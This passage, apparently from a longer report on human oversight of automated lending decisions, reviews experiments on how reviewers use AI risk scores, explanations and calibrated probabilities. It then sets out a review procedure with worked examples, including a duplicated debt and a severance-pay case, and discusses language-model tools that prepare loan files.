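In every pair, exactly one applicant got the loan. A loan reviewer normally judges each application against a cut-off and can approve both applicants or neither, so the experiment cannot show how often people make low-side or high-side overrides, or whether an AI makes them more cautious overall. Most pairs also differed in gender or nationality, so people may have paid more attention to these characteristics than they would in ordinary applications.

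Every applicant in the trust game had 300 points and could afford to return the loan, so the game measured willingness to repay. Many real borrowers, however, default because they lose a job or face an unexpected bill. The game included nothing like an affordability check.

The researchers also deliberately gave the professionals the same facts as the AI, so nobody could phone an applicant, ask for a payslip or learn that she was about to start a better job. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no chance to do. The experiment is good evidence of how people weigh the same data as a model, but it provides little evidence of what they can add by finding out more.

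### Laypeople with a risk score

Earlier experiments had raised doubts about how well people use risk scores. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would default, or whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some also saw a model's prediction. The loan model was trained on a lending company's records. The researchers structured payments to reward honest predictions, and varied how and when participants saw the model's prediction.

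Participants could not judge how accurate they or the model had been, and they relied on the model no more when it was right than when it was wrong. This is a serious problem for any lender that tells its staff to override the system when they have good reason to, because a reviewer can follow that instruction only if she can recognise when her judgment is better than the system's recommendation.

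In a talk on this work, summarised in NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen reported that people who saw a risk score showed additional bias and became more risk-averse. In lending, this could lead reviewers to decline applicants they would otherwise have approved, even if the score was correct. The participants were not loan officers, and experienced professionals might react less. But the bankers in the later European experiment also failed to benefit from good advice, so professional experience alone does not seem to solve the problem.

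### Explanations increased agreement with wrong advice

An explanation of a model's reasoning might help reviewers who cannot tell when the model is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people recruited online. Each participant read 11 facts about each of ten loan applicants, such as income and loan amount, and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

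The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also had a dashboard that showed, for example, which facts had influenced the AI most and what change in the applicant's profile would have reversed its recommendation. The third got the same explanations from a simple chatbot with fixed questions. The fourth had a version of this chatbot that compared the AI's reasoning with the facts the participant had named as most important. The last group could ask questions in their own words, and a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 answered them.

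| What participants saw | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Simple chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot that compared reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

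Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. People with a GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the recommendation. When they had first been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer about nine times out of ten.

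Always following the AI would have given a score of 70%, higher than any group achieved. Participants gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong, and many also ignored advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. An explanation can be clear and accurate about how the model reached a recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. If the model declines an applicant because her record shows no income, the explanation will correctly cite the missing income, but it won't show that she has a pension nobody entered. The reviewer has to check the recorded income against a document, and a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may make that check seem unnecessary.

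The reviewer in the experiment had only the 11 facts the AI had used. Applicants know their own income and can spot an error in the income figure, so this finding does not weaken the case for explaining decisions to them.

The 70% correction rate assumed for the example lender looks optimistic for reviewers who get no new information. Even without explanations, participants kept only 57% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, and that figure leaves out the applicants whom both they and the AI had misjudged. Trained staff may do better, especially if they form a view before they see the score, so the order in which a reviewer reads the file is part of the design of each review.

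### More accurate probabilities did not change decisions

A lender might also try to help reviewers by giving them calibrated probabilities, meaning that out of 100 applicants with a predicted 80% chance of repayment, 80 do repay. The break-even rule depends on calibrated probabilities, but people may not react to them as the rule requires.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 175 people in the United States to play loan officers. Each read details of 20 loans and rated how likely they were to approve each one. They then saw a model's predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. A correct decision earned up to 10 cents and a wrong one cost up to 10 cents. Different groups saw different versions of the model's predictions. Calibration had reduced the average gap between predicted and actual repayment rates from 6.4 percentage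 points to 0.6.

Calibrating the model's predictions made almost no difference to the participants. Their ratings matched the calibrated predictions no more closely than the uncalibrated ones, and they did not trust the model more. This is not very surprising, because a reviewer who sees 20 loans would struggle to notice a gap of six percentage points.

The researchers also tried adjusting the displayed number to allow for the way people perceive probabilities. In prospect theory, a psychological theory of decisions under risk, people feel a stated probability p as

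w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers set γ to 0.71, the value an earlier international survey had estimated for Americans. At this value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. Someone told that an applicant has a 10% chance of default may therefore react as if the risk were considerably higher. This could be one reason risk scores made people more cautious in Green and Chen's experiments.

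The system would have to display about 97% to make a 90% chance of repayment feel like 90%. When Nizri and colleagues combined this kind of correction with calibration, participants' ratings followed the model more closely than with calibration alone, but their stated trust in the model again did not change.

Copying this method would be risky for a lender. At the example lender, a loan to an applicant with a 90% chance of repayment would only break even, but the reviewer would see 97% and might think the loan clearly profitable. The false number could also mislead anyone who later read the file. Reviewers who follow the model more closely will also follow more of its mistakes, so closer agreement with the model doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate.

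### People against automated underwriting in car loans

Field studies use real money and borrowers, so their results are more relevant to a lender. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared automated and human underwriting in a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. Automated underwriting earned 10.2% more profit per loan and had a 6.8% lower default rate. If 100 of every 1,000 loans approved by people defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 approved automatically would default.

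The gap was wider for risky and complex loans, and also at underwriting thresholds where staff might have had their own reasons to approve a loan. The researchers call this an agency conflict. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to approve an application that falls just short of a limit. The researchers' *Rise of the Machines* slides cite earlier evidence that some loan officers manipulate an applicant's data to get a loan approved.

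This evidence supports the new German rule against paying credit staff by the number of approvals. It also means that people with good judgement can still produce poor results. An underwriter may recognise that a loan is risky but approve it because the bonus is worth more to her than the lender's eventual loss.

The study compares underwriters with an algorithm that replaces them. It does not show how well the same underwriters would have done if they had started from the algorithm's recommendations and changed only some of them.

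### Lenders who could adjust the score

Costello, Down and Mehta tested that kind of arrangement in *Machine + Man* (2019, published version 2020). They worked with a credit scoring company whose clients used its model to decide each month how much credit to give their business customers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider in the company's software that let them raise or lower the machine's score.

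*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) discusses the experiment. The main result is that lenders' departures from the recommended credit line were followed by larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. The lenders seem to have had useful information about their customers that the model lacked. For example, a supplier who deals with a shop every month may hear that the shop has won a large contract well before the payment appears in any credit file.

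Part of this result may have other explanations, because each lender chose which customers to use the slider on. A customer with a higher credit line can place bigger orders even if the lender's judgement added nothing. A lender that takes the trouble to adjust a customer's score may also chase that customer's unpaid bills harder. The comparison between lenders with and without the slider avoids these problems because the researchers assigned the slider at random. As reported earlier, the lenders without it were just as good at judging customers with little on record.

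The study of a Chinese small-business lender by Chen and colleagues is consistent with the more favourable results. Its loan officers were more useful because of outside information, such as the firm's prospects, support from the owner's family and explanations for irregular cash flow. The officers added less to profit when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The comparison was not randomised, so officers may have gathered more information about some kinds of applicant than others.

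A lender may also be able to make its staff more critical of the system. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers in a field experiment decided more accurately and fairly when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. The study, *The Power of Disagreement*, had a different result from the chatbot experiment, where tools meant to help people examine the AI's reasoning made them agree with it more. An explanation gives reviewers reasons for a recommendation, whereas encouraging them to question it leads them to look for reasons against it.

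### Why discretion helped some lenders

Discretion helped most when reviewers could get information the model lacked and had no personal reason to misuse it. Reviewers who only reweighed the data the model had already used rarely improved on its recommendations.

Suppose 100 declined applicants each have an estimated 14% chance of default, above the example lender's 10% break-even point. At that risk, the lender loses an average of 240 euros per loan. If a reviewer approves 30 of these applicants because they make a good impression on paper that has nothing to do with repayment, the lender can expect to lose 7,200 euros.

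Now suppose the reviewer phones all 100 applicants and finds that 30 have just started a permanent job. Their true chance of default is 6%, and the other 70 have a chance of about 17%. The model's estimate of 14% was correct on average but did not distinguish between the two groups. A loan at 6% risk earns 240 euros on average, so approving these 30 applicants earns the lender 7,200 euros. The reviewer makes the same number of overrides in both cases.

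A hundred 15-minute phone calls would take 25 hours, and the 7,200 euros would pay for those hours several times over. The lender would gain much less from the calls if only two of the 100 people had a new job, or if reviewers believed everyone who claimed to have one. Reviewers therefore need a way to verify what they hear, which is harder for some circumstances than for others.

The experiments also differ in how much the person making the decision had at stake. A supplier who extends credit bears the loss if the customer does not pay, while the bankers in the European experiment stood to gain or lose a few cents. An employee who receives a bonus for approvals may gain from a bad loan. A lender that introduces human review without changing such incentives may get very different results from those in the experiments.

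### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on this kind of evidence, he argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who has the final say. In his view, that person takes the blame if something goes wrong, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

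Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before using it, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then be able to examine and reject these justifications.

His argument was about governments, but the law makes it especially relevant to credit. Under EU and UK data protection law, the special safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved. A lender can therefore reduce its obligations to the applicant by adding a competent reviewer with real authority. The evidence suggests that this reviewer may not improve the decision if she has no information beyond the model's data. The applicant would then lose a right to contest the decision and gain nothing in return. The EU's credit directive reduces this risk because it gives applicants a right to a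 review even if a person took part in the original decision.

The strongest objection to Green's view is that much of his evidence comes from people who could only reconsider the facts the model already had. If the system counted an applicant's benefit income as zero, she needs a reviewer who will check her bank statement and correct the figure. Such a correction may matter in only a few files, so an average over all reviewed files can hide its value.

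People may also be entitled to a hearing even if hearings do not make decisions more accurate on average. A refused applicant may accept the outcome more readily if someone has listened to her and answered her objections. But Green's concern applies here too, because a hearing that rarely changes the result can persuade people to accept a system that treats them badly. A lender that defends its reviews on this ground therefore still needs to know how often they correct a mistake.

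Another reply is that removing reviewers would leave a faulty model just as faulty, with no one to correct even its obvious mistakes. Green could accept this, because he asks for evidence that oversight works and does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. The Joint Research Centre's team reached a similar position in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which recommends clear guidelines on when to override an AI, continuous monitoring of the results, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

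The AI Act requires only part of what Green's test does. A lender must describe its human oversight and assign it to competent people, but it does not have to show, before it starts using the model, that these people make better decisions with the model than the model would make alone.

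## Reviewing a single decision

Reviewers help mainly by finding information the model did not have, so they should spend most of a review checking the data and asking the applicant questions. The order of the steps also matters, because a reviewer who has seen the system's recommendation can no longer judge the file independently of it.

| Step | What the reviewer needs | What to hide | Sign of failure |
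|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm identity and data | Application, credit report, original documents | Score and recommendation | Nobody opens the documents |
| 2. Check eligibility and legal bars | Each rule and the data that triggered it | Details where "met" or "not met" is enough | Declines that the documents contradict |
| 3. Form a provisional view | Income, spending, debts, loan terms | Score, recommendation, name, sex, nationality | First views that always match the system |
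| 4. Compare it with the score | Score, cut-off, main inputs and their values | Protected characteristics | Reviewers who always give way, or never do |
| 5. Ask about gaps | The exact gap and a way to reach the applicant | Data unrelated to the question | No calls, or calls only to some groups |
| 6. Decide | All the evidence and the power to change the outcome | Approval targets | Decisions within seconds |
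| 7. Record the reason | The evidence behind the decision | Sensitive details that played no part | Identical wording in many files |
| 8. Write the explanation | The recorded reason and the final inputs | Other people's data | A reason that is not in the file |
| 9. Explain how to challenge it | A contact, a deadline, useful documents | Nothing further | Applicants who do not know they can object |

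These signs call for a closer look but prove nothing by themselves. A 15-second review may be fine if the applicant is 16 years old, but not if the file contains 30 pages of bank statements.

### Checking documents and legal bars

Experienced staff can easily miss a forged document. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each received between 42 and 47 financial documents, such as bank statements and payslips. AI agents had replaced the real holder's name, address and account numbers with an invented applicant's, and left the amounts and dates unchanged. The researchers asked for an ordinary review and did not mention forgery.

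Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) cited something the forgers had changed. In all 14, the reviewer had noticed numbers that did not match, such as an account number with different endings on two pages of one statement. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 documents that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another document. Several reviewers also complained of uneven backgrounds or cropped text, which the genuine statements had too.

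Three reviewers are too few to estimate how often the profession misses forgeries. The study also included no unaltered documents, so it cannot show how often reviewers would suspect an honest applicant. The authors list the company Scam.ai as their affiliation. Still, the results suggest that a lender should use software to compare names and numbers across documents, and confirm any doubtful details with the employer or bank.

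The reviewer checks eligibility second because a mistyped date of birth can make an adult look too young to borrow. The reviewer also needs to know whether a rule comes from the law or from the lender. A senior employee may be able to waive the lender's own minimum income requirement, but nobody at the lender can waive a legal prohibition.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need. A lender could have one employee check identity and residence status, then pass the file to a reviewer under a case number. Supporting documents need masking as well as the application form, because a German payslip can reveal the applicant's religion through church tax. The reviewer needs the net pay but not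 the church tax line. She should still be able to open the original if a figure looks wrong, and the system should log that she did.

### Judging first or seeing the recommendation first

In Green and Chen's loan experiment, participants forecast each borrower's chance of default and received a score of

1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A forecast of 20% for a borrower who repaid earned 0.96. People without a model averaged 0.757. Those who saw the model's prediction at once averaged 0.802, while those who made their own forecast first and then revised it averaged 0.813. The model alone scored 0.823, so judging first closed about half of the remaining gap.

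Some of this gain may have come from practice. Participants who judged first already averaged 0.799 before they saw the model's prediction for each borrower, probably because they had learned from its earlier predictions. They still could not tell when the model was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment on this question and similarly found that judging first brought people's reliance on the AI closer to the right level, but did not necessarily help them recognise when it would do better than they would.

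The closest comparison with professionals comes from medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with each X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so recording findings first added no measurable time.

For findings that experts usually agree about, the radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. At these rates, judging first produces more correct answers overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold isn't reliable, because the differences are too small and there are too few groups.

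Reviewers can also anchor on their own first judgement. The eight radiologists changed only 5% of their answers that disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues also found that when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion than those who had seen the AI's findings from the start.

Judging first is still better for a lender that uses review to catch the system's errors, because it helps most when the system is wrong. The reviewer can enter "approve", "decline" or "unsure", along with the fact that matters most. This entry also lets the lender check later whether the recommendation changed her mind. Time pressure may reduce the benefit of judging first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice carried about half the weight in pathology experts' final estimates, and more under time pressure.

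Showing reviewers the recommendation after the file has no effect if the queue already reveals it. A reviewer who receives only declined applications knows the system's recommendation before opening a file. Mixing in the random sample of approvals would hide it, except when an applicant has asked for a review of a refusal. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register planned experiments, lists a trial that varies the order for participants who include experienced loan underwriters, and its results could provide more direct evidence.

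### Comparing the score and asking the applicant

In the fourth step, the reviewer sees the score, the cut-off and the inputs that affected the score most, with the value the model used for each. She can then catch errors such as an income of 0 euros for a borrower who submitted a payslip. She might miss this error if she knew only that income lowered the score.

The field experiment on loans described by ASU News supports showing evaluators the main inputs. The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the factors behind a recommendation. Those who saw them did not disagree with the recommendation much more often, but they were more often right when they did, because they noticed when the factors contradicted one another. Joint decisions rejected fewer good borrowers without a significant increase in loans that later defaulted, although too much disagreement made decisions worse.

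The experiment also varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant. *The Power of Disagreement* reports that joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the improvement differed between versions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report from a field experiment at an Asian microloan company that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both extensive information and machine explanations. Having extensive information may be why explanations helped here, whereas in the chatbot experiment they led people to accept wrong advice about 11 facts.

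The form that reviewers fill in can discourage them from disagreeing with an automated recommendation. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a recommendation can become the real decision if disagreeing takes more justification than agreeing. If a reviewer can confirm a decline with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, she has a reason to confirm it. A lender can avoid this by requiring reviewers to give one specific piece of evidence for either choice.

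By this stage the reviewer knows which facts could change the result and can ask the applicant about them. "Your credit report lists two car loans with the same instalment. Are they separate loans?" is easier to answer than "Is there anything else we should know?", which leaves the applicant to guess what matters. The reviewer can also name the document that would settle the question. Everyone with the same gap in their file should get the same question.

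### A debt recorded twice

Suppose a nurse takes home 2,500 euros a month and spends 1,700 on essentials. She applies to borrow 9,000 euros over four years, repaying 220 euros a month. Her credit report shows a card with a payment of 60 euros and two car loans with payments of 290 euros each. The car loans have different lenders but the same start date and original amount. Her bank statements show only one payment of 290 euros a month.

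This does not prove that the report contains a duplicate. The nurse might have two loans and have stopped paying one, which would be a reason to decline. The reviewer enters "unsure, depends on the second car loan" and then opens the recommendation. The system has scored her at 574 against a cut-off of 600 and recommends declining her application, mainly because of her debt payments.

The reviewer asks about the two entries. The nurse sends a letter showing that the first lender sold the loan to the second in March, and the second lender confirms it. The first lender had never closed its entry. The reviewer removes the duplicate and runs the score again.

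| | Two car loans | One car loan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt payments | €640 | €350 |
| Points for debt payments | 12 | 41 |
| Points for number of open loans | 18 | 27 |
| Points for everything else | 544 | 544 |
| Score | 574 | 612 |
| Left each month after essentials and all instalments | −€60 | €230 |

The nurse now passes both the score and the affordability check, so the reviewer approves the loan. The reviewer could write in the record: "The credit report listed one car loan twice. The transfer letter, the new lender's confirmation and bank statements show a single payment of 290 euros. After I removed the duplicate, the score rose from 574 to 612. The applicant has 230 euros left per month. I approved the loan without an override."

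If the lender's model also uses the bureau's score, that score may still reflect the duplicate. The lender then needs a new bureau score, or the rerun will correct only part of the error. The lender should also report the duplicate to the bureau, since the next lender will otherwise see it too.

### Correcting an input or overriding a score

In the nurse's case, the reviewer replaced a false input, and the same model with the same cut-off produced a different recommendation. Another reviewer with the same letter should reach the same result. This was not an override, because an override means departing from a recommendation based on correct inputs. That decision rests on the reviewer's judgement that the score is wrong for the applicant.

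Now suppose that six recent credit applications had lowered the nurse's score by another 20 points. Her corrected score would be 592, and the system would still recommend a decline. Removing the duplicate would give the reviewer no further reason to approve, because the corrected score already reflects it. The reviewer could approve the loan only as a low-side override, with separate evidence that 592 understates the nurse's ability to repay.

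Confusing corrections with overrides distorts what the lender learns. If staff record corrections as overrides, those loans will tend to perform well and make the reviewers' judgement look better than it is. The lender may then give reviewers more discretion when it should be repairing its data. Recording overrides as corrections is more dangerous, because a reviewer who wants to approve someone can keep changing the income or living costs until the score reaches 600.

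To prevent this, the system should keep the old value, the new value, the document that supports the change and every rerun. A second person should confirm any correction that moves an applicant across the cut-off. Reviewers must also correct errors that favour the applicant, such as a debt missing from the report. If nearly every correction raises the score, they may be looking only for errors that hurt the applicant.

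Some accurate inputs are still misleading, like the zero income of the man who was living on severance pay before his pension. Entering his future pension as current income would falsify the record. The reviewer should leave the income field as it is and explain his circumstances when giving the reason for an override.

### The reason and the letter

A recorded reason should include a fact specific to the applicant. "Insufficient income" could be true of 80 files out of 100, and a reviewer could have picked it because it was the first item in a menu. A colleague can check a reason such as "Payslips show 1,450 euros, application stated 2,100". A useful test is whether that colleague could understand the decision from the record alone.

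The lender has to write the explanation after the rerun. If the nurse scores 592, a letter the software drafted before the correction would give her debt payments as the reason. The final letter might read: "We declined your application mainly because you had applied for credit six times in three months. We had also counted your car loan twice. We have corrected this, but your score is still too low. If any of the six applications is not yours, please send us the details."

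The last sentence shows her what she could usefully challenge. In the letter, the lender should also tell her how to reach a person, the deadline for doing so, and whether she can add documents. A different employee should handle the challenge and form their own view before reading the first reviewer's reason.

### One reviewer or two

For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Its checklist gives no estimate of what the extra checks cost or how many errors they catch. The example lender's 300 flagged declines, 60 of them wrong, allow a rough comparison if reviewers work at the same speed and make mistakes at the same rate as before.

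| Arrangement | Hours | Wrong declines corrected | Right declines wrongly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 42 | 24 |
| A second reviewer must agree to each reversal | 122 | 29 | 2 |
| Two review every file and a third settles disagreements | 223 | 47 | 7 |

Having a second person approve each reversal adds little work because only 66 files need another look. It protects the lender from bad loans, but 13 more applicants remain wrongly refused. The third arrangement does better on both bad loans and wrongful refusals, but takes more than twice as long as a single reviewer. If the lender gains or loses 300 euros on each reversal, this arrangement earns about 6,700 euros more than a single reviewer, or roughly 55 euros per extra hour.

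The calculation assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently. But two people with the same training and the same incomplete file will often make the same mistake, and a second reviewer who has read the first decision may agree with it. If neither reviewer had opened the nurse's bank statements, both would probably have declined her. A lender could use the third arrangement only for contested refusals and large loans, and in other cases give a single reviewer more time to contact the applicant.

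### Files that language models summarise or draft

Some lenders now use language models to prepare part of the loan file. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype for company loans at Erste Bank in Austria. A model first turns the lending policy into separate rules, which experts can inspect and correct. It then checks each application against each rule and gives a verdict with cited evidence. In the test, it applied 36 rules to 11 real applications.

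The applications contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures from policy that the bank allows but staff must document. The prototype marked 11 of them and found others that staff had overlooked. It missed one because the application also listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they applied to. A model could easily make a similar mistake with the nurse's two car loans.

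The tool marked 106 of the 396 checks as something other than compliant, nearly ten per application. Some were false alarms, but their share is unknown because Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert. The study did not measure whether reviewers made better decisions with the tool, or how long they needed to work through ten findings.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) gives an idea of that workload in another field. It assessed about 7,000 machine checks on 200 applications and found that 76% needed no human intervention because they were either correct or obviously wrong. That leaves about eight checks per application for a person to investigate, and an evaluator may not know in advance which ones they are.

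Lenders could send staff only the model's low-confidence outputs. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes this for small-business loans, after three experts had assessed 70 samples over three rounds. But if a credit report lists two car loans, the model will report both with high confidence, so staff would not see that output.

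The prototype in *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) shows reviewers the predicted risk, the factors behind it, the relevant policy text and portfolio statistics as separate items that they can trace. In a test with 28 questions, its best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26. The test of the whole system used a single applicant and checked that all the parts were present and valid. None of the project's research questions covers whether reviewers make better decisions with the prototype.

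A lender can also have one system check what another has written. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) proposes labelling each claim in a machine-written investment memo as supported by the source, contradicted or unverifiable before a person reads it. In a credit file, this would catch a summary stating an income of 5,200 euros when the payslip showed 2,500. But it would miss the duplicate loan, because a summary listing two car loans would match the incorrect credit report and be labelled as supported.

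The reviewer therefore needs access to the source page for each figure in a summary, and to documents that the model did not read. She should open the source for any figure that could change the outcome. The summary must also leave out verdicts such as "applicant appears overextended", because a reviewer who reads one sees a recommendation before she has formed her own view. In the nurse's case, the reviewer needed the bank statements and the transfer letter to correct the figure of 640 euros for monthly debt payments.

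## Weighing circumstances the data do not capture

The nurse's credit report contained a false figure, and her score rose once the reviewer corrected it. Other applicants' data are accurate but still misleading. Someone who moved from Warsaw to Berlin in the spring, for example, has no German repayment record. To judge these applications, a reviewer has to estimate how the applicant's income and costs are likely to change during the loan, and find evidence for that estimate.

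### How accurate data mislead

Many application forms have one field for monthly income, which suits borrowers whose income is stable. A teacher who normally takes home 2,700 euros a month might receive 1,750 in parental allowance while on leave. If she returns to her full hours in five months, an assessment based on 1,750 understates what she can afford to repay during most of a four-year loan. If she returns half-time and pays for childcare, she may have less than 1,750 to spend. The reviewer needs to know her return date and agreed hours.

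Irregular work causes a different problem. A camera operator who earns 6,000 euros in each of four busy months and 1,200 in each of the other eight averages 2,800 a month. Her last three bank statements could suggest either a high income or a very low one. The average is also misleading because it hides the quiet months. With essential costs of 2,300 euros and an instalment of 220, she is 1,320 euros short in each quiet month. If five quiet months come in a row, she needs 6,600 euros in savings to cover the shortfall.

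Better models could handle some of these cases without a reviewer. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes models that summarise a year of account activity by average income, income variability, overdrafts and money left after essentials. Such a model could recognise that the camera operator saves in busy months. The article quotes the Bank for International Settlements as saying that non-traditional data can significantly improve predictions for people whose usual credit scores are imprecise. But past transactions can't show that a contract ends next month.

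The same data could help applicants with a thin file, meaning too little credit history for a reliable score. Recent immigrants often have one because credit bureaus mostly hold national records, so ten years of repaid loans in Poland may not appear in Germany. People who have always paid in cash also have thin files.

A single category for benefits on a form does not show how secure each benefit is or how long it will last. A permanent disability pension can be safer than a salary during a probation period, while a child allowance stops on a known date.

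Illness or separation can leave a credit record damaged long after the applicant's finances have recovered. Four payments missed during a hospital stay look the same in the data as four missed through overspending. Most lenders in a survey by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, give no new credit to anyone with a recorded payment default (*Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness*, 2026). FIN-FSA reminded them that a default is not an absolute barrier to credit, and that they must consider the number and causes of an applicant's defaults.

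After a separation, the data may also list a joint loan that the former partner now pays. The reviewer cannot remove it for that reason alone, because the applicant usually remains liable for the whole debt if the partner stops paying. The reviewer could remove it if a letter from the other bank released the applicant from the loan, but not on the basis of a private agreement between the former partners.

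### The special-case role

Staff at German banks told Züger and colleagues about two such cases. In the first, parents on parental leave wanted a home loan. The banking expert who described the case had never expected the bank to make such a loan, but an employee found the application reasonable and suggested processing it entirely by hand. The second was the man with the severance pay, whom the system would always have declined. Neither account includes figures or repayment outcomes, so the two cases don't show how well staff judged the risk.

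The researchers propose a "special case handling role" for someone who recognises that a case lies outside what the system can process and has the authority to handle it differently. They add it to nine roles that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors had described, such as correcting a system's errors.

The man with the severance pay gets a red light, so a person has to notice the problem despite a clear recommendation. An adviser at a branch may notice it. If the man applies online, he may be the only person who knows about the pension. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave more applicants in that position.

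Staff also need to be able to use this authority without undue risk to themselves. If a bank blames a loan officer whenever a loan she approved as an exception defaults, but never learns which of the applicants she refused would have repaid, refusing is safer for her. Züger and colleagues list fear of consequences among the factors that can make staff less willing to depart from a recommendation.

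The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser to business customers told the researchers he had heard colleagues in the credit department reject a customer whose finances looked fine, because the bank had once had a default in the customer's sector. One default is very weak evidence that a sector is riskier than others. If 3% of loans default in every sector, the chance of at least one default among 20 loans is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. A bank with 20 loans in each sector would therefore exclude nearly half of its sectors by chance alone if it avoided every sector where it had seen a default.

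A financial researcher described a bank that rejects a loan if an employee has a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looks good. The employee may have noticed something real, such as an applicant who could not explain her own payslip. The employee can record an observation like this for a colleague to check. If the employee can't say what caused the feeling, the applicant has no way to respond to the concern.

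### The severance case in figures

The German adviser gave no amounts, so this example uses invented ones to show how a reviewer could assess the case. A couple wants to borrow 16,000 euros over seven years for a new heating system. The instalment would be 250 euros a month, and their living costs are 2,400 euros a month. They have 40,000 euros in severance pay after tax, and their pension starts in ten months.

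Until then they need 10 × (2,400 + 250) = 26,500 euros, which leaves 13,500 in savings. After that, a pension of 2,900 euros covers the 2,650 they need each month with 250 to spare, but a pension of 2,500 leaves them 150 euros short every month.

The remaining savings could fill that gap, since a borrower may repay from income or savings. After ten months, 74 instalments remain, so covering a gap of 150 euros a month would take 11,100 euros and leave the couple with 2,400 euros at the end of the loan. On paper, the loan is affordable even with the lower pension, but only if nothing goes wrong for seven years.

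A two-month delay in the pension changes this. The couple then spends 31,800 euros before the first pension payment and has 8,200 left. With the lower pension, they need 72 × 150 = 10,800 euros to cover the rest of the loan, so their savings run out nearly a year and a half before the last instalment. With the higher pension, the delay costs them 5,300 euros in savings, but they can still repay the loan.

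The reviewer can also test a smaller loan. At the same interest rate of about 8%, monthly instalments of 100 euros would repay a loan of roughly 6,400 euros over seven years. The lower pension covers exactly that instalment and living costs.

| Instalment and start of pension | Savings when the pension starts | Pension of €2,900 | Pension of €2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250, on time | €13,500 | €250 left each month | €150 short each month; €2,400 in savings at the end |
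| €250, two months late | €8,200 | €250 left each month | €150 short each month; savings run out |
| €100, two months late | €10,000 | €400 left each month | Costs exactly covered; €10,000 in savings at the end |

The smaller loan helps only if the couple can manage with a cheaper repair. If they buy the same heating system and cover the 9,600-euro shortfall from their savings, they will have 400 euros left when the delayed pension starts.

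The pension notice is the most important document because the safety of the larger loan depends on the size of the pension. The reviewer also needs a bank statement showing the severance pay, as well as the cost of the couple's health insurance, part of which an employer may previously have paid. With proof of a 2,900-euro pension, the reviewer has good grounds for a low-side override. If the pension is 2,500 euros, offering the smaller loan would be better than approving or declining the whole amount. In both cases the couple could still spend the savings on something else, which is less of a risk with a monthly salary.

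### Which circumstances may count

A lender can let reviewers consider a circumstance if it meets four conditions:

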